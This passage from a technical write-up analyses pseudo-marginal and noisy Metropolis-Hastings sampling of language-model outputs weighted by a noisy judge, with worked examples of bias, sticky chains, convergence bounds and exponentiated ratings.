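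The errors cancel when the acceptance probabilities are averaged. With exact weights, the chain moves from A to B with probability 1/4 per step. When the stored value is 3, A is overrated and the probability falls to 1/6, so the chain stays at A too long. When the stored value is 1, A is underrated and the probability rises to 1/2, so the chain leaves too soon. While the chain is at A, the stored value is 3 three quarters of the time and 1 the rest of the time, so the average probability is 3/4 × 1/6 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/4, the same as with exact weights.

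The same imbalance makes the stored score a poor measure of quality. The judge's scores for A average 2, but the stored scores average 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 1 = 2.5, because the chain holds on to high scores longer. In general, the average stored score of an output x is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[W^2 \mid x]}{\mathbb{E}[W \mid x]} = w(x) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(W \mid x)}{w(x)}.$$

The inflation grows with the variance, so of two outputs with the same true weight, the one the judge scores less consistently will look better. This makes stored scores unsuitable for reporting the outputs' quality or choosing the best one in the sample. Scoring the kept outputs again after the run fixes this, as it does for the winner of a best-of-N contest.

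### Where the method came from

The idea began in physics. Kennedy and Kuti had proposed a method that used a noisy estimate of the acceptance probability itself. Such an estimate can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and detailed balance then fails. To fix this, Lin, Liu and Sloan's *A Noisy Monte Carlo Algorithm* (2000) made the noise part of the state and returned to the Metropolis rule.

They compared the two methods on a toy system with five states and an average energy of 0.180086, using a million samples for each result. At a noise variance of 5, the older method gave 0.1931, about 130 standard errors too high, while the new one gave 0.1795, within one standard error of the true value. At a variance of 50, the new method gave 0.1794 and still showed no sign of bias, though its standard error of 0.0017 was twelve times as large as with little noise.

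Many of these estimates were negative, up to 44 percent of them at the highest noise level. Lin and colleagues handled this by running the chain on absolute values and putting the sign back when they computed averages:

$$\langle O \rangle = \frac{\langle O \cdot \mathrm{sign} \rangle}{\langle \mathrm{sign} \rangle},$$

where O is the quantity of interest and the angle brackets on the right are averages over the chain. This gives correct averages, but the states that the chain visits no longer follow the target distribution. It is therefore no help to someone who wants a sample of texts, and a judge that sometimes returns negative weights needs a different fix.

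Beaumont introduced the method to Bayesian statistics in a 2003 paper in *Genetics*. His version estimates an intractable probability by averaging N simulations, and it reuses the old average after a rejection. Andrieu and Roberts credit him with noticing that the resulting acceptance ratio is exact for a larger state. They generalised the argument, gave the method its present name and worked out much of its convergence theory. They also compared it with the variant that redraws the current estimate at every step.

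Zhu and Lu's language-model sampler stores the accepted response's weight between Metropolis-Hastings steps. That weight is random because it contains averages over small batches of candidate continuations, so it would vary even if the reward model always gave the same text the same score.

### Lucky scores and sticky chains

The method keeps the target exact, but one very high score can hold the chain at the same output for a long time. Suppose the judge gives A a score of 200 with probability 1/100 and 0 otherwise. The average is still 2, so the target is still 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. The program leaves B only when it proposes A and the judge returns 200, which takes 200 steps on average. Once at A, it proposes B half the time and accepts it with probability 1/200, so it stays for 400 steps on average. The chain still spends twice as long at A as at B, but a round trip takes 600 steps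 on average, compared with six when the weights are exact.

Sherlock, Thiery and colleagues (2013), in *On the efficiency of pseudo-marginal random walk Metropolis algorithms*, call such a run of rejections a sticky patch. Andrieu and Roberts saw the same thing in an experiment where a chain chose between two statistical models with known probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. When they estimated each weight from a single, badly placed random draw, the chain accepted only 1.2 percent of proposals, and over 450,000 steps its running estimates appeared to have settled when they hadn't. When they used five draws per estimate, with each later draw moving toward more probable values, and a fifth as many steps, the acceptance rate rose to 52 percent, close to the 50 percent expected with exact weights. A flat plot of running averages is therefore weak evidence that a noisy chain has converged, and it makes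 sense to check the length of the longest runs of rejections.

For proposals drawn afresh from the base model, Wang's convergence rate puts a number on the slowdown. The chain on pairs is itself a chain with independent proposals, so the rate depends on the largest ratio of target to proposal probability among pairs:

$$R = \max_{x,W} \frac{\tilde{\pi}(x,W)}{p(x)\,Q(W \mid x)} = \frac{W_{\max}}{Z}.$$

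Here W_max is the highest score the judge can give to any output, and each step multiplies the worst-case error by 1 − 1/R. In the running example, R is 4/3 with exact weights, so each step cuts the error to a quarter. When A's score is 1 or 3, R is 2 and each step halves the error. When A's score is 0 or 200, R is about 133 and each step reduces the error by only 0.75 percent.

If scores have no upper limit, R is infinite. Andrieu and Roberts prove that the chain then can't converge geometrically, meaning that its error doesn't shrink by a constant factor per step. This result requires the outputs with unbounded scores to have positive total probability under the target. Their argument is that the chance of leaving a pair is at most roughly proportional to 1/W once W is large, so for any positive rate, there are pairs that the chain leaves more slowly. They also prove that if the ratio of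 score to true weight is bounded and a standard condition holds, the noisy chain converges at a uniform geometric rate whenever the exact chain does, although the rate is usually worse.

The negative result applies to exponentials of ratings with normally distributed noise because they have no upper limit, whereas a weight that is a probability can't exceed 1.

### How much noise to accept

The program can reduce the noise by averaging several judge scores for each proposal and storing the average. The average is still unbiased, so the target doesn't change, but each proposal needs more judge calls. With a fixed total number of calls, the best number per proposal balances faster mixing per step against fewer steps.

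Statisticians usually measure the noise as the standard deviation of log W for a given output. Doucet and colleagues recommend about 1.0 if the chain with exact weights would mix well and about 1.7 if it would mix badly. When this is unknown, as it usually is, they suggest 1.2. They get these values by minimising an upper bound on computing time that holds for general proposals.

Sherlock and colleagues study proposals that take small random steps in a space of very many dimensions. They find an optimal noise variance of 3.283 (a standard deviation of about 1.8), with an acceptance rate of 7 percent, compared with an optimal rate of 23.4 percent without noise. The two results agree fairly well, because a small-step chain in many dimensions mixes slowly even with exact weights.

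These are large amounts of noise. At a standard deviation of 1, a score can easily be off by a factor of two or three in either direction, and more precision still isn't worth the extra computation. If log W is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the noise inflates stored scores to an average of e ≈ 2.7 times the true weight.

Both recommendations assume that the noise is normally distributed on the log scale, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of scores averaged. They also assume the same noise distribution for every state, which Sherlock and colleagues call unrealistic. Judges often violate this assumption, for instance by scoring clear cases consistently and borderline ones erratically. The recommended numbers are therefore a starting point for a judge whose weights vary by large factors in both directions, but a poor guide for one whose errors are bounded.

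### A refresh that keeps the target

To rescore the current output x validly, the program has the judge score it again and replaces the old score W with the new score W' with probability min(1, W'/W). Otherwise, it keeps W. This is a Metropolis-Hastings step on output-score pairs in which only the score can change, so it leaves the same distribution of pairs stationary.

In the running example, a new 3 always replaces a stored 1, but a new 1 replaces a stored 3 only a third of the time. Moves in the two directions are equally likely, with probability 1/6 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/12 from 1 to 3 and 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12 from 3 to 1. Accepting every new score would break this balance by replacing too many of the high scores.

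Maire, Douc and Olsson (2014), in *Comparison of asymptotic variances of inhomogeneous Markov chains*, call this random refreshment. They prove that adding a refreshment step before each ordinary step never increases the long-run variance of averages over the outputs, under a mild condition on the chain's correlations. But their comparison is per step, so it doesn't account for the extra judge call each refresh requires.

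In the example, refreshing before every step makes each step reduce the error to a third of its previous value instead of a half. Two ordinary steps use the same number of judge calls and reduce it to a quarter, so refreshing is worthwhile only if generating a proposal takes much more compute than judging it. Refreshing also doesn't free a badly stuck chain. If A's stored score is 200 and the judge's other possible score is 0, the program rejects every new score that would help.

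The algorithm Lin and colleagues used in 2000 already depends on this step. It evaluates the current and proposed states with the same noise. A judge could do something similar if its randomness came from a random choice among, for example, ten grading prompts. The program would grade the current output and the proposal with the same prompt, and occasionally propose a different prompt under the refresh rule. A prompt that doubles every score would then have no effect on comparisons between outputs. If the program never changed the prompt, it would sample from that prompt's own target, which is the frozen-score problem again. This scheme is also exact, but it replaces the fresh draw for each proposal, so a program can't mix the two rules freely.

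### The judge's probability of "yes" as a weight

Some language model judges meet the method's conditions without any correction. *Generative Verifiers (2024)* trains a language model to answer whether a solution is correct, and uses the probability of the "Yes" token as the score. The model can reason in writing before it answers. *Crossing the Reward Bridge (2025)* also uses a verifier's confidence, as the reward in reinforcement learning, because it is more informative than the verdict alone.

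When the judge reasons first, its probability of "yes" depends on what it happened to write. Let r be the reasoning. The overall chance of a yes is

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(\text{yes} \mid x, r).$$

The program samples one r and reads off W = P(yes | x, r). The average of W over all the reasoning the judge might produce is the sum above, so W is an unbiased estimate of P(yes | x). This works even if the judge is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though its systematic errors still affect the target distribution.

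Suppose the judge's reasoning about one output leads to a yes-probability of 0.9 three quarters of the time and 0.1 otherwise, while another output always gets 0.35. The averages are 0.7 and 0.35, so if the base model produces the two equally often, the chain returns the first twice as often as the second. The scores the chain stores for the first output average 0.87, which overstates the judge's average approval of 0.7.

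The weight has to be the probability itself. If the program used the odds, P(yes)/P(no), the first output's weight would average 6.8, whereas the odds of its average probability are only 2.3. Someone might want to target the average odds, but they aren't the odds of a yes. Powers of the probability are easier to use. For a weight of P(yes | x)², the program can sample two independent pieces of reasoning and multiply their yes-probabilities, since the average of a product of independent numbers is the product of their averages. Squaring a single W would add its variance to the average weight.

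A judge can also write its confidence as a number, such as "80 percent". This number is an unbiased estimate of the judge's average written confidence, so the chain is again exact. But that average may differ from the probability that the judge says yes, in which case the two define different targets.

Because these weights can't exceed 1, R is at most 1/Z, where Z is now the chance that the judge approves a random draft from the base model. After n steps the error is at most (1 − Z)ⁿ. If the judge approves a tenth of drafts, 44 steps bring the error below one percent, no matter how much its reasoning varies.

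The recommended noise levels can be misleading here. A judge whose reasoning makes it nearly certain might give every output a yes-probability of 0.99 on half its calls and 0.01 on the rest. The standard deviation of log W is then 2.3, and averaging four calls brings it down to about 1. But nearly all of that noise comes from scores that are far too low, which only make the program reject a proposal. A score can be at most about twice as high as it should be, so the chain can't get badly stuck. With one call per proposal, the error halves at every step. Averaging four calls doesn't improve that rate from the worst starting point, because all four can come out at 0.99, and it requires four times as many calls per step.

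### Yes-or-no votes

As in rejection sampling, the program can also use a bare verdict, with W equal to 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. This is a noisier estimate of P(yes | x) than the judge's stated probability. The chain starts at an output that got a yes and can never move to one that got a no, so the current output's score is always 1 and the program doesn't need to store it. The chain moves to the proposal if the proposal gets a yes, and otherwise stays where it is.

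With fresh drafts from the base model, this is rejection sampling with repeats. The chain moves to the same outputs that rejection sampling would keep, and the number of times each one repeats depends only on how many drafts it takes to get the next acceptance. In this case the program can and should drop the repeats that come from rejections, since they add noise and no information.

The chain becomes more useful when proposals stay close to the current output. *Pseudo-marginal Sampling for Selective Inference* (He and Liu, 2026) uses it for a statistics problem with the same structure. Analysts often choose which hypothesis to test after looking at the data, which makes ordinary tests overconfident. One correction compares the real result with simulated datasets that would have led to the same choice. The choice may involve randomness, such as a random split of the data, so a dataset has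 only some probability of leading to it. That probability corresponds to P(yes | x). The program can't calculate it, but it can rerun the selection procedure and check whether the result is the same choice.

Rejection sampling simulates a new dataset each time and wastes nearly every run if the choice is rare. He and Liu instead make a small change to the current dataset and accept it if the procedure makes the same choice again. The proposal they use for the change satisfies detailed balance for the distribution of datasets before selection. They prove that this gives the same chain of datasets as the usual pseudo-marginal rule with a stored score. In their experiments, their method was often hundreds of times as efficient as rejection sampling for the same amount of computation.

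Local proposals help if a yes is much more likely near the typical accepted dataset than overall. If a yes is rare even there, the chain has the same low acceptance rate, and its successive states are also correlated.

A language model could propose local changes by rewriting part of the current output. The program would accept a rewrite if the judge approves it and it also passes a random check based on the ratio of lengths. Suppose, ignoring the length check, that the judge approves one fresh draft in 1,000 but one in five rewrites of an already approved text. Rejection sampling then needs an average of 1,000 judge calls per output, while the chain moves once every five calls on average. The chain needs fewer calls overall if it reaches a text effectively independent of its starting text in fewer than 200 moves. For long solutions it may need more, since most rewrites leave the opening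 unchanged.

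## Asking the judge again at every comparison: Monte Carlo within Metropolis

When scores are retained, one score that is too high by chance can keep the chain at the same output for hundreds of steps. Monte Carlo within Metropolis, also called noisy Metropolis-Hastings, avoids this by redrawing the current output's score at every comparison. Medina-Aguayo, Lee and Roberts (2018), in *Stability of Noisy Metropolis-Hastings*, trace its use to at least a 2000 analysis of household disease outbreaks. However, redrawing usually makes the chain settle on a distribution other than the target, and if there are infinitely many possible outputs, the chain may not settle at all.

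### The rule and its bias

Each step works as in the pseudo-marginal method, except that the judge scores both the current output x and the proposal x' with fresh randomness. The program moves to x' with probability min(1, W'/W), where W and W' are the new scores of x and x', and then discards both scores.

This takes two judge calls per step instead of one. Since no score survives the step, the chain's state is just the output, and the chance of accepting x' from x is an average over both scores:

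$$\tilde{\alpha}(x, x') = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left\{1, \frac{W'}{W}\right\}\right].$$

For the target to satisfy detailed balance, the acceptance probability from x to x', divided by the one from x' to x, must equal w(x')/w(x). The rule with exact weights, min(1, w(x')/w(x)), satisfies this condition. The averaged rule generally doesn't, because averaging the capped ratio of noisy scores gives a different result from capping the ratio of their averages. Dividing by a noisy score makes the ratio too high on average, and the cap then lowers any ratio above one to one.

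In the running example, the judge rescores A as 1 or 3 each time the program proposes moving from A to B. The program accepts B with probability 1 or 1/3, which averages 2/3 instead of the correct 1/2. From B, it always accepts A. Half of all proposals are the other output, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 1/3 and from B to A with probability 1/2. Moves in the two directions are equally frequent when A's share is 0.6, since 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.4 × 1/2, so the chain gives A less than its target share of 0.667.

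The pseudo-marginal chain uses the same scores and gets the right answer because the score it holds is 3 for three quarters of its time at A. Redrawing the score makes 1 and 3 equally likely at every comparison, so the program leaves A too often.

With two outputs, this shortfall always goes the same way if the judge scores only one of them inconsistently. Suppose x' always gets the score c, while the score W of x varies. Since min(1, W/c) equals W/c times min(1, c/W), the long-run odds of x to x' are

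$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\min(1, W/c)]}{\mathbb{E}[\min(1, c/W)]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[W\,g(W)]}{c\;\mathbb{E}[g(W)]}, \qquad g(W) = \min(1, c/W).$$

High values of W go with low values of g, so the average of their product is at most the product of their averages, and the odds are at most w(x)/c. An output whose score varies between calls to the judge therefore appears less often than it should. If one output scores 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance and the other always scores 1, the two should appear equally often, but the first appears only 47 percent of the time.

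The bias is milder when the judge is equally noisy for every output. Suppose each score is the true weight times a random factor with the same distribution for every output. Two outputs with equal weights then appear equally often, by symmetry, but outputs with different weights appear at more similar rates than they should. If the factor is 1/2 or 3/2 for both A and B, A's share is 0.629, closer to the target than when only A's score varies.

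With three or more outputs, the chain's long-run distribution usually has no simple formula. Medina-Aguayo and colleagues point out that a chain that redraws the scores at every comparison is not reversible in general, so probability can circulate among the outputs even in the long run.

The bias can also be very large. With the judge from the previous section that gives A a score of 200 once in a hundred calls and 0 otherwise, A's share falls from 67 percent to 1 percent. The redrawn chain leaves A almost as soon as it proposes B, because A's new score is nearly always 0, and it can return only when A scores 200.

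Another problem is that the ratio is undefined when both scores are zero. Medina-Aguayo and colleagues list three options: accept the move, reject it, or score both outputs again until one score is positive. They warn that these behave differently. Suppose a yes-or-no judge approves one output with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.4. Accepting the move when both scores are zero gives odds of 1.77:1, while the other two options keep the intended 2:1.

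Averaging several fresh scores on each side reduces the bias. In the running example, A's share rises from 0.600 with one score to 0.632 with two, 0.650 with four and 0.661 with ten. The gap to the target is roughly 0.06/N for N scores.

### Two experiments

Medina-Aguayo and colleagues illustrate the effect of averaging with a standard normal target. The estimated weight at each point is the true weight times log-normal noise with mean 1, whose logarithm has variance 5. The standard deviation of a single estimate is therefore about twelve times its mean. They ran the redrawn chain for 100,000 steps with N = 10, 100 and 1,000 estimates per average. The chain seemed to have a stationary distribution for each N, and its estimated density approached the target as N grew. Even at N = 1,000, the averaged estimates had a relative error of about 0.38.

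Their other experiment compares redrawn and retained scores directly. It uses a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen quantity changes over time and each observation adds noise to it. The chain samples the model's parameters, and the weight depends on the probability of the observed data, which the program estimates by simulation. In this particular model the probability can also be worked out exactly, so they could run an exact chain for comparison. With N = 250 simulated paths per estimate, the mean acceptance rates were:

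| Chain | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 0.256 |
| Retained estimates | 0.104 |
| Redrawn estimates | 0.283 |

The retained chain visibly got stuck, and the correlation between successive states seemed to fade faster in the redrawn chain. But the redrawn chain accepted more often than even the exact chain, which suggests that noise caused some of its extra movement. The same happens in the running example, where the redrawn chain switches outputs on 40 percent of steps and the exact chain on 33 percent. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that a redrawn chain is sampling well. With N = 750, the retained chain mixed better and the redrawn chain's distribution moved closer to the correct one, so the choice between them mattered less.

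### Chains that drift away

So far the redrawn chain has had a stationary distribution, although the wrong one. Medina-Aguayo and colleagues also construct chains that have no stationary distribution. Their target is a geometric distribution on the positive integers, in which 1 has probability 1/2 and each later number is half as probable as the one before. Each number could stand for the length of a text.

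In one of their simulations, the chain proposes going up by one with probability 3/4 and down by one with probability 1/4. With exact weights, the program accepts a step up with probability 1/6 and always accepts a step down. The chain therefore moves up with probability 1/8 and down with probability 1/4, so it stays among the small numbers.

Now suppose each weight is multiplied by a noise factor of either about 0.27 or about 1.61, with an average of 1. The larger factor is six times the smaller one. Proposed steps down are still always accepted, because their ratio with exact weights is 6 and the noise can't reduce it below 1. But on about a quarter of proposed steps up, the current number gets the low factor and the proposal gets the high one, which raises the ratio from 1/6 to 1. The overall chance of moving up becomes 0.254, slightly more than the 0.25 chance of moving down, so the chain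 drifts toward larger numbers and eventually leaves any given number for good.

This happens because the acceptance probability is capped at 1. Favorable noise can't raise the probability of accepting a step down above that cap, so it helps only the steps up. With retained scores, the same judge and proposals give a chain that converges geometrically to the target, because the scores have an upper limit.

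The chain can drift away even without the upward proposals in that example. In another construction, it proposes up and down equally often, but the judge's low score for the number m is about 1/m³, 1/m² or 1/m, depending on whether m leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by three. When both scores are low, two out of every three steps up lead to a much higher score, so the program accepts them, and it nearly always rejects the corresponding steps down. On the remaining step up, the proposal's low score is far below the current one, but the chain can get across when the proposal receives a high score. If the high score is at least 4, this unevenness in the judge's noise makes the chain drift away.

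By contrast, the redrawn chain converges geometrically for any positive noise if the noise factor has the same distribution everywhere, steps up and down are equally likely to be proposed, and the target's logarithm is concave. The retained chain can't converge geometrically if the noise has no upper limit.

### What can go wrong with finitely many outputs

This kind of drift requires infinitely many possible outputs, and a language model with a limit on output length has only finitely many. If all scores are positive, the redrawn chain accepts every proposal with positive probability, so it can reach every output that the exact chain can. If the proposals are also fresh drafts from the base model, the redrawn chain has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it.

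A finite limit can still turn drift into extreme bias. If the chain with the 3/4 upward proposals can't go above 1,000, it has a stationary distribution, but its average is about 939, compared with the target's average of 2. A sampler that revises texts in small steps could in principle fail the same way by producing texts close to the length limit, and running it longer would not help.

Fresh drafts are safer. Suppose the judge's scores never exceed W_max. Then W'/W is at least W'/W_max, which can't exceed one, so the cap has no effect on this lower bound. Averaging over the judge's randomness and multiplying by the chance of proposing x' gives

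$$P(\text{next output is } x') \;\ge\; \frac{p(x')\,w(x')}{W_{\max}} = \frac{\pi(x')}{R}, \qquad R = \frac{W_{\max}}{Z},$$

whatever the current output is. It follows that the chain converges even with infinitely many outputs, that its error shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/R or better at each step, and that every output keeps at least 1/R of its target probability. In the running example R is 2, so A's share can't fall below 1/3. With the judge that returns 0 or 200, R is about 133 and the guaranteed share is half a percent, not far below the actual 1 percent.

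### When averaging enough scores is enough

As N grows, averaging eventually stops the drift in the two examples above. Medina-Aguayo and colleagues prove this under general conditions, starting from an exact chain that converges geometrically. They require the relative error of the averaged scores to become small for all outputs at once, so that a single N is large enough everywhere. They also need one of two further conditions:

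- The average of the true weight divided by the averaged score tends to 1 for all outputs at once, which limits how often scores come very close to zero.
- Proposals don't jump too far toward improbable outputs.

Under these conditions, the redrawn chain also converges geometrically when N is large enough. With one more mild assumption about the exact chain, the redrawn chain's stationary distribution approaches the target as N grows.

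Some judges fail the requirement that errors shrink for all outputs at once. In a variant of the second drifting example, the judge's high score at m is m, and it occurs with probability about 1/m. For any number N of scores averaged, when m is large enough, all N are almost always the same low number. Averaging them then changes nothing, so the chain drifts away for every N. This can't happen with finitely many outputs and positive scores, although the necessary N may be impractically large.

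The theory also shows that the total variation distance between the stationary distribution and the target is at most a constant times log N / N^(1/3), provided the relative variance of a single score is below some fixed limit for all outputs. If all higher moments have such limits too, the exponent can be arbitrarily close to 1. The constant depends on the chain and is unknown in most applications, so users can't work out from this result how many judge calls to make.

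Alquier, Friel and colleagues (2014), in *Noisy Monte Carlo*, use a more explicit bound due to Mitrophanov. Suppose the exact chain's distance from its target is at most Cρⁿ after n steps from any starting point. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the exact and noisy chains after one step from the same output. Two such chains that start together then never differ by more than

$$\left(\lambda + \frac{C\rho^{\lambda}}{1-\rho}\right) D,$$

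where λ is the smallest whole number (zero or more) for which Cρ^λ is at most 1. The bound doesn't depend on the number of steps, so errors don't keep accumulating, and it also limits the long-run bias.

For fresh drafts, Wang's result gives C = 1 and ρ = 1 − 1/R, where R is now the largest ratio of π(x) to p(x), so the bound simplifies to R times D. In the running example, R is 4/3. The two chains differ only in their probability of leaving A, which is 1/3 for one and 1/4 for the other, so D is 1/12. The bound is 0.111 and the actual bias is 0.067. But if the target makes some output a thousand times more probable than the base model does, an error of 0.001 in the move probabilities is enough to make the bound useless.

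Andrieu and Roberts prove a related result that favours redrawing. If the exact chain converges at a uniform rate, and averaging makes the relative errors small for all outputs at once, the redrawn chain's rate can get arbitrarily close to the exact chain's. This isn't true of retained scores in general, because averaging doesn't lower the highest possible score. They assume that the redrawn chain has a stationary distribution, but the drifting examples show that it may not. They also note that finite chains often meet the requirement that the exact chain converge at a uniform rate.

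Uniformly small errors are a strong requirement if the judge is much less reliable on unusual texts. Medina-Aguayo, Rudolf and Schweizer (2018), in *Perturbation Bounds for Monte Carlo within Metropolis via Restricted Approximations*, allow larger errors for outputs farther from the centre of the target. They still need some guarantee that the noisy chain doesn't drift far from the centre. Without one, they confine the chain to a central region that expands as N grows. In their example with a normal target, the estimation error grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The confined chain's distance from the target falls at least as fast as 1/log N however quickly the error grows, and at least as fast as log N / N if the target's probability falls faster than the error rises. They also give examples in which the confined chain converges to the target and the unconfined one doesn't.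 A sampler could similarly reject texts of a kind that the judge is known to score erratically, but it would then never return them.

### The case for redrawing

A redrawn chain moves more freely, and a small bias can do less harm than a stuck chain, but the running example gives only weak support for redrawing. Each redrawn step cuts the error from the starting point to a sixth, compared with a quarter for exact weights and a half for retained scores. But a redrawn step takes two judge calls, and two retained steps cut the error to a quarter without introducing any bias. For the same number of judge calls, the retained chain also has less random error when estimating A's share. If judge calls are negligible and only the number of steps matters, redrawing has a lower mean squared error for about the first 24 steps, after which its bias outweighs the advantage.

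The case for redrawing scores is far stronger when rare, extreme scores affect all outputs alike. Suppose a fault in the judge inflates any text's weight about a hundredfold on one call in a hundred. A's score is usually 1 and occasionally 101, while B's is usually 0.5 and occasionally 50.5, so the averages are still 2 and 1. With retained scores, each step reduces the worst-case error by only 1.5 percent, and reaching one percent takes about 300 steps. With redrawn scores, each step cuts the error to about a quarter of its previous value, and A's long-run share is 0.664 instead of 0.667. Few users would run hundreds of extra steps to remove so small a bias.

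So redrawing did almost no harm with this judge, but it did a great deal of harm with the one that gives only A the occasional 200. The harm depends on whether the noise is similar for all outputs. The size of the noise doesn't explain the difference, since both judges occasionally give scores far above the average. A user who wants to redraw should therefore score a varied set of outputs repeatedly and check whether some get much less consistent scores than others.

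Alquier and colleagues found that an inexact sampler did better in practice than an exact one. They estimated a parameter of the Ising model, which is a grid of cells with values of 1 or −1. The parameter sets how strongly neighbours tend to agree. The acceptance ratio includes a ratio of two intractable sums, which the program can estimate from simulated grids. The exchange algorithm uses one simulated grid per step and samples the exact target because of a special symmetry. Averaging over 100 grids gives a more precise estimate but breaks the symmetry, so the sampler becomes inexact.

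They ran each sampler for 30 seconds on each of 20 datasets small enough for them to compute the correct answer. The inexact sampler's estimates were much less biased than those of the exact exchange algorithm, which they attribute to better mixing. The inexact sampler isn't quite the redrawn rule, because it estimates the ratio directly instead of scoring each side separately. Also, in a longer run the exact sampler's error would keep shrinking, while part of the inexact sampler's error would remain.

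Doll and Freeman reported an even more favourable result in an earlier physics paper, *Decisions, Decisions*. They added unbiased Gaussian noise to the acceptance ratio of the Metropolis rule in simulations of a particle trapped between two fixed atoms. Noise proportional to the ratio had little effect as long as the ratio was more than twice the noise. The effect is small even when the noise is exactly half the ratio. If one output should be half as probable as the other, the calculated ratio of the two acceptance probabilities is then 0.54 instead of 0.50.

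Noise of a fixed absolute size did more harm. It caused noticeable systematic errors when the program set its step size to accept half the proposals. Smaller steps, with 80 percent acceptance, largely removed these errors. Fixed noise matters most when two states have very different probabilities, and small steps avoid such comparisons.

These results apply only partly to judges. Doll and Freeman's noisy ratio has the correct average, but the ratio of two noisy scores usually doesn't. In the running example, the ratio of B's score to A's averages 2/3 instead of 1/2, which accounts for the whole bias. Doll and Freeman's advice about small steps may help a sampler that edits the current text slightly, because the two versions will often have similar weights and noise, while fresh drafts can differ greatly in both.

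A user can also estimate the bias without knowing the true weights, by running the chain with N scores per average and again with 2N. If the bias is roughly proportional to 1/N, as in the running example, the difference between the two results is about half the bias of the first run. Going from one score to two raises A's share from 0.600 to 0.632, and adding the same increase again gives 0.663, close to the target of 0.667. This corrects an estimated frequency, but the sampled outputs still follow the biased distribution.

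## Turning ratings into weights: why an unbiased rating is not enough

A judge's probability of "yes" can serve as a weight directly, but many judges return a rating, say from 1 to 10, which the program has to convert. The usual conversion is exponential. Let S be the rating from one call, r(x) the average rating of output x over many calls, and β a positive number that sets how strongly ratings count. The intended target is

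$$\pi(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta r(x)}}{Z}.$$

Reinforcement learning for language models often maximises the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the base model, a measure of how far training has moved the model. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* shows that the target above is exactly the distribution that maximises this objective. Faria and Smith, whose β is the reciprocal of the one used here, therefore present sampling as a way to reach the goal of such training without changing the model.

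But noise affects the two routes differently. The training objective is linear in the reward, so replacing r(x) with a noisy rating that averages to r(x) leaves the objective unchanged on average. A sampler exponentiates each rating before the noise can average out, which changes the target distribution.

### The tilt toward erratic ratings

Suppose the program rates each proposal once, computes W = exp(βS) and retains it. The pseudo-marginal proof still applies, but the weight it delivers is the average of W, so the outputs follow

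$$p(x)\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta S}\,\big|\,x\big]$$

up to a constant. Because the exponential curves upward, a rating two points too high adds more to the weight than a rating two points too low takes away. The average of exp(βS) is therefore larger than exp(βr(x)) whenever the rating varies at all. This would be harmless if it raised every weight by the same factor, but the factor is larger for outputs that the judge rates less consistently.

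If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ(x), and the program averages K independent ratings before exponentiating, the extra factor is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\beta^2\sigma^2(x)}{2K}\right).$$

Suppose two outputs have equal base probabilities and equal mean ratings, and β = 1. The judge's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 for one output and 0 for the other. With one rating per proposal, the noisier output's weight is on average 1.65 times what it should be, and that output makes up 0.622 of the sample instead of 0.5. Averaging four ratings before exponentiating reduces its share to 0.531, whereas averaging four exponentials would make the weight less noisy but leave the share at 0.622.

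Keeping the factor below 1.05 takes about 10β²σ² ratings per proposal, or 11 in this example and 93 if β is 3. Large values of β are not unusual. Faria and Smith show that, under strong assumptions, picking the best of n outputs resembles sampling with a β that grows with n. For n = 100, their formula gives a β of about 2.4 divided by the standard deviation of the reward across outputs. If the judge's noise is half that standard deviation, an output with noisy ratings would appear about twice as often as a consistently rated one with the same mean.

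This also happens when ratings aren't normally distributed. Suppose β = 0.5 and the judge always rates one output 5, but rates another 1 or 9 with equal chance. The first output has a weight of exp(2.5) = 12.2. The second has a weight of either 1.6 or 90.0, which averages 45.8, so it makes up 79% of the sample even though both outputs have an average rating of 5.

We can express this tilt in rating points by finding the constant rating that would give the same average weight. That rating is log E[exp(βS)]/β, which is 7.65 for the erratic output. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity as an objective in reinforcement learning. For small β it is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a positive β makes it risk-seeking. In the retained chain, the erratic output even appears more often than one that the judge always rates 7. It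 gets 58 percent of the sample in that comparison, whereas weights based on the mean ratings would give it 27 percent.

A user searching for bad outputs may want weights that grow as the rating falls, such as exp(−βS). That function also curves upward, so erratic ratings again raise an output's average weight. An output that the judge rates 1 half the time and 9 the other half would look worse than one it always rates 5.

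The same problem arises in statistics when a simulation is too slow to run at every step of a Markov chain. Researchers instead fit a fast approximation to the logarithm of the target density and treat its errors as normally distributed. Averaging the exponential of the approximation over those errors multiplies the density by exp(s²/2) wherever the error has standard deviation s. *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (Roberts, Dietze and Huggins, 2026) gives an example in which the fit looks reasonable but the resulting distribution is concentrated almost entirely at the point where the approximation is most uncertain. Putting an upper limit on the approximation stabilised the result.

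The upper limit of a rating scale limits how much noise can inflate an output's weight, but this helps only when β is small. On a scale from 1 to 10, noise can inflate the weight of an output with a mean rating of 5 by a factor of at most 5.5 if β is 0.5, and at most about 9,800 if β is 2.

The same researchers propose another remedy in *Propagating Surrogate Uncertainty in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026). They draw one complete version of the uncertain function, work out the distribution it implies, and average these distributions over many draws. For a judge, this means keeping each output's rating fixed within a run and pooling the samples from many runs. In the example with 5 against 1 or 9, the erratic output gets 0.88 of the sample in half the runs and 0.12 in the others, so its pooled share is 0.5, as intended.

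But this works only because the example has two outputs. Suppose instead that the judge always rates a million texts 5 and rates another million either 1 or 9. In each run, about half a million of these erratic texts get a frozen 9 and take most of the sample. The erratic texts together again get 0.79 of the sample in every run, so pooling runs doesn't help.

### What redrawing does to ratings

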